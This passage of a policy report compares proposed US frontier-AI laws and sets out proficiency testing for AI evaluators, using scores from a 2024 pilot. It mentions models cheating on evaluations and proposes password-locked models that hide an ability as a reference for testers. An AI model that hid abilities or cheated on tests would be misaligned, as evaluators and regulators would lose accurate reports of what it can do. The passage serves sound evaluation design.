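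The regulator would need much more money than the centre has now. If five developers each needed 20 evaluators, at $300,000 a year per evaluator, the total would be $30 million a year, three times the centre's current budget. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures also wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, so the government could stop a model well before it had the evaluators to test one.

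### What the bills would do to state law

Earlier proposals would have overridden many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework on frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its effect on state law made it worse than nothing. The narrower July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI, as Policy Gradients noted. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would override state laws.

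By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Contact | Who tests | Who can stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Licensed private organisations that the largest developers hire | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | No new state rules on the same subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Regulator in Commerce | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | Stronger state laws survive |
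| MONITOR Act | Regulator in Commerce | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Regulator in Commerce | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | The government, if it persuades a court | Overrides some laws; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

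The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier AI laws. If all three keep their laws, Alder will have more paperwork, but it will still have to report incidents even if Congress passes nothing.

### Testing the testers

A licence shows that a tester has qualified staff and good procedures, but not that it gets the right answer. Laboratories in other fields check this with proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to every laboratory, compares the results and investigates the outliers. American medical laboratories usually get five samples three times a year, and for most tests at least 80% of their answers have to be right. They are not allowed to compare answers before the deadline or send the samples to another laboratory. A laboratory that keeps failing can lose the right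 to run the test.

Organisers often give each laboratory a score:

*z* = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ allowed spread

A *z* between −2 and 2 is fine. Beyond 3 in either direction, the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

The 2024 pilot, in which three government institutes tested the same Llama model, shows how this could work for AI. On the maths test they scored 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9%. If the middle score is the reference and the allowed spread is 1.5 points, Singapore's *z* is (89.9 − 94.8) ÷ 1.5, or about −3.3. That would have prompted its testers to look for the bug that they did have.

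On the reading test, the same rule would have flagged the wrong institute. The scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7, so the American institute's *z* was about 3.5. That institute had spent more effort on its instructions and had no bug, and its score was probably the best of the three as a measure of what the model *can* do. AI testers would therefore need two kinds of exercise. In one, they all follow the same written procedure, and any large difference suggests a mistake. In the other, they use their own methods to get the most out of the model, and the organiser examines the low scores most closely. The organiser would also have to read the logs behind the high scores to check whether a model had cheated.

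A middle score is a poor reference if most testers share a fault. An organiser could get a better reference by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers have already built models like this. The organiser would use the password to measure the ability and see which testers could find it without the password.

Exercises like these would need a model that stays the same, tasks that neither the model nor the testers had seen before, and enough results to estimate how much testers normally disagree. An open-weight model would do, because every tester can run an identical copy. With one result from each of three testers, the estimate of normal disagreement could easily be wrong by half. With ten testers, the typical error falls to about a quarter. Three testers could do about as well by repeating the exercise five times with different tasks. That may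 be the only option for classified cyber tests, since few testers have the clearances.

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory could be a good organiser for a proficiency test. Its AI Technology Evaluation already tests models on what PYMNTS calls blind datasets, though in a proficiency test many testers would test the same model. The laboratory is separate from the centre, but both belong to NIST, so an outside body might have to mark the centre's own results. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes another candidate, a laboratory that doesn't exist yet but would develop test methods for Commerce and could recruit on terms closer to industry's.

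### How the designs compare

Nobody has fully tried any of these designs on frontier AI, so the entries in this table are judgements.

| | Several government testers, one contact | Licensed private testers | Shared audit | Regulator that tests and decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies get comparable tests | Fairly likely, if agencies use the contact | Doubtful if companies pick testers | Likely among companies that join | Likely, because the law covers all of them |
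| Testers agree with one another | Only with shared methods and proficiency tests | Same, and harder with more testers | Rarely checked, since one auditor does each test | Rarely checked, since there is one main tester |
| Scores stay comparable over time | Fairly good | Poor if companies switch testers | Good while the method stays the same | Good, with proper records |
| Authorities' demands fit together | Better within one government | Little change unless authorities accept the reports | Best of the four | Better at federal level; states can add more |
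| Resistance to capture | Mixed, because the testers share a political boss | Weak if companies choose; better with a clearinghouse | Depends on who chooses the auditor | Strong against loss of business, weaker against politics |
| Security of secrets | Good, with cleared staff | Weakest, because more organisations hold them | Mixed; classified work stays separate | Good, if evaluators work on company premises |
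| Cost | Moderate, mostly public | Mostly on companies | Lowest in total | Highest for the public |
| Speed | Could start without a new law | Needs licensing rules first | Needs agreement between governments | Slow to set up, then probably quick |

A government can also combine these designs. Government staff could run the classified and biological tests, which involve the most dangerous information. A clearinghouse could assign private auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and several governments could then accept the auditors' reports.

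Proficiency testing could begin before Congress passes any legislation. The six companies in the White House accord are about to hire external auditors. The companies could have each auditor that evaluates models test the same open model, and publish how much the results differ.
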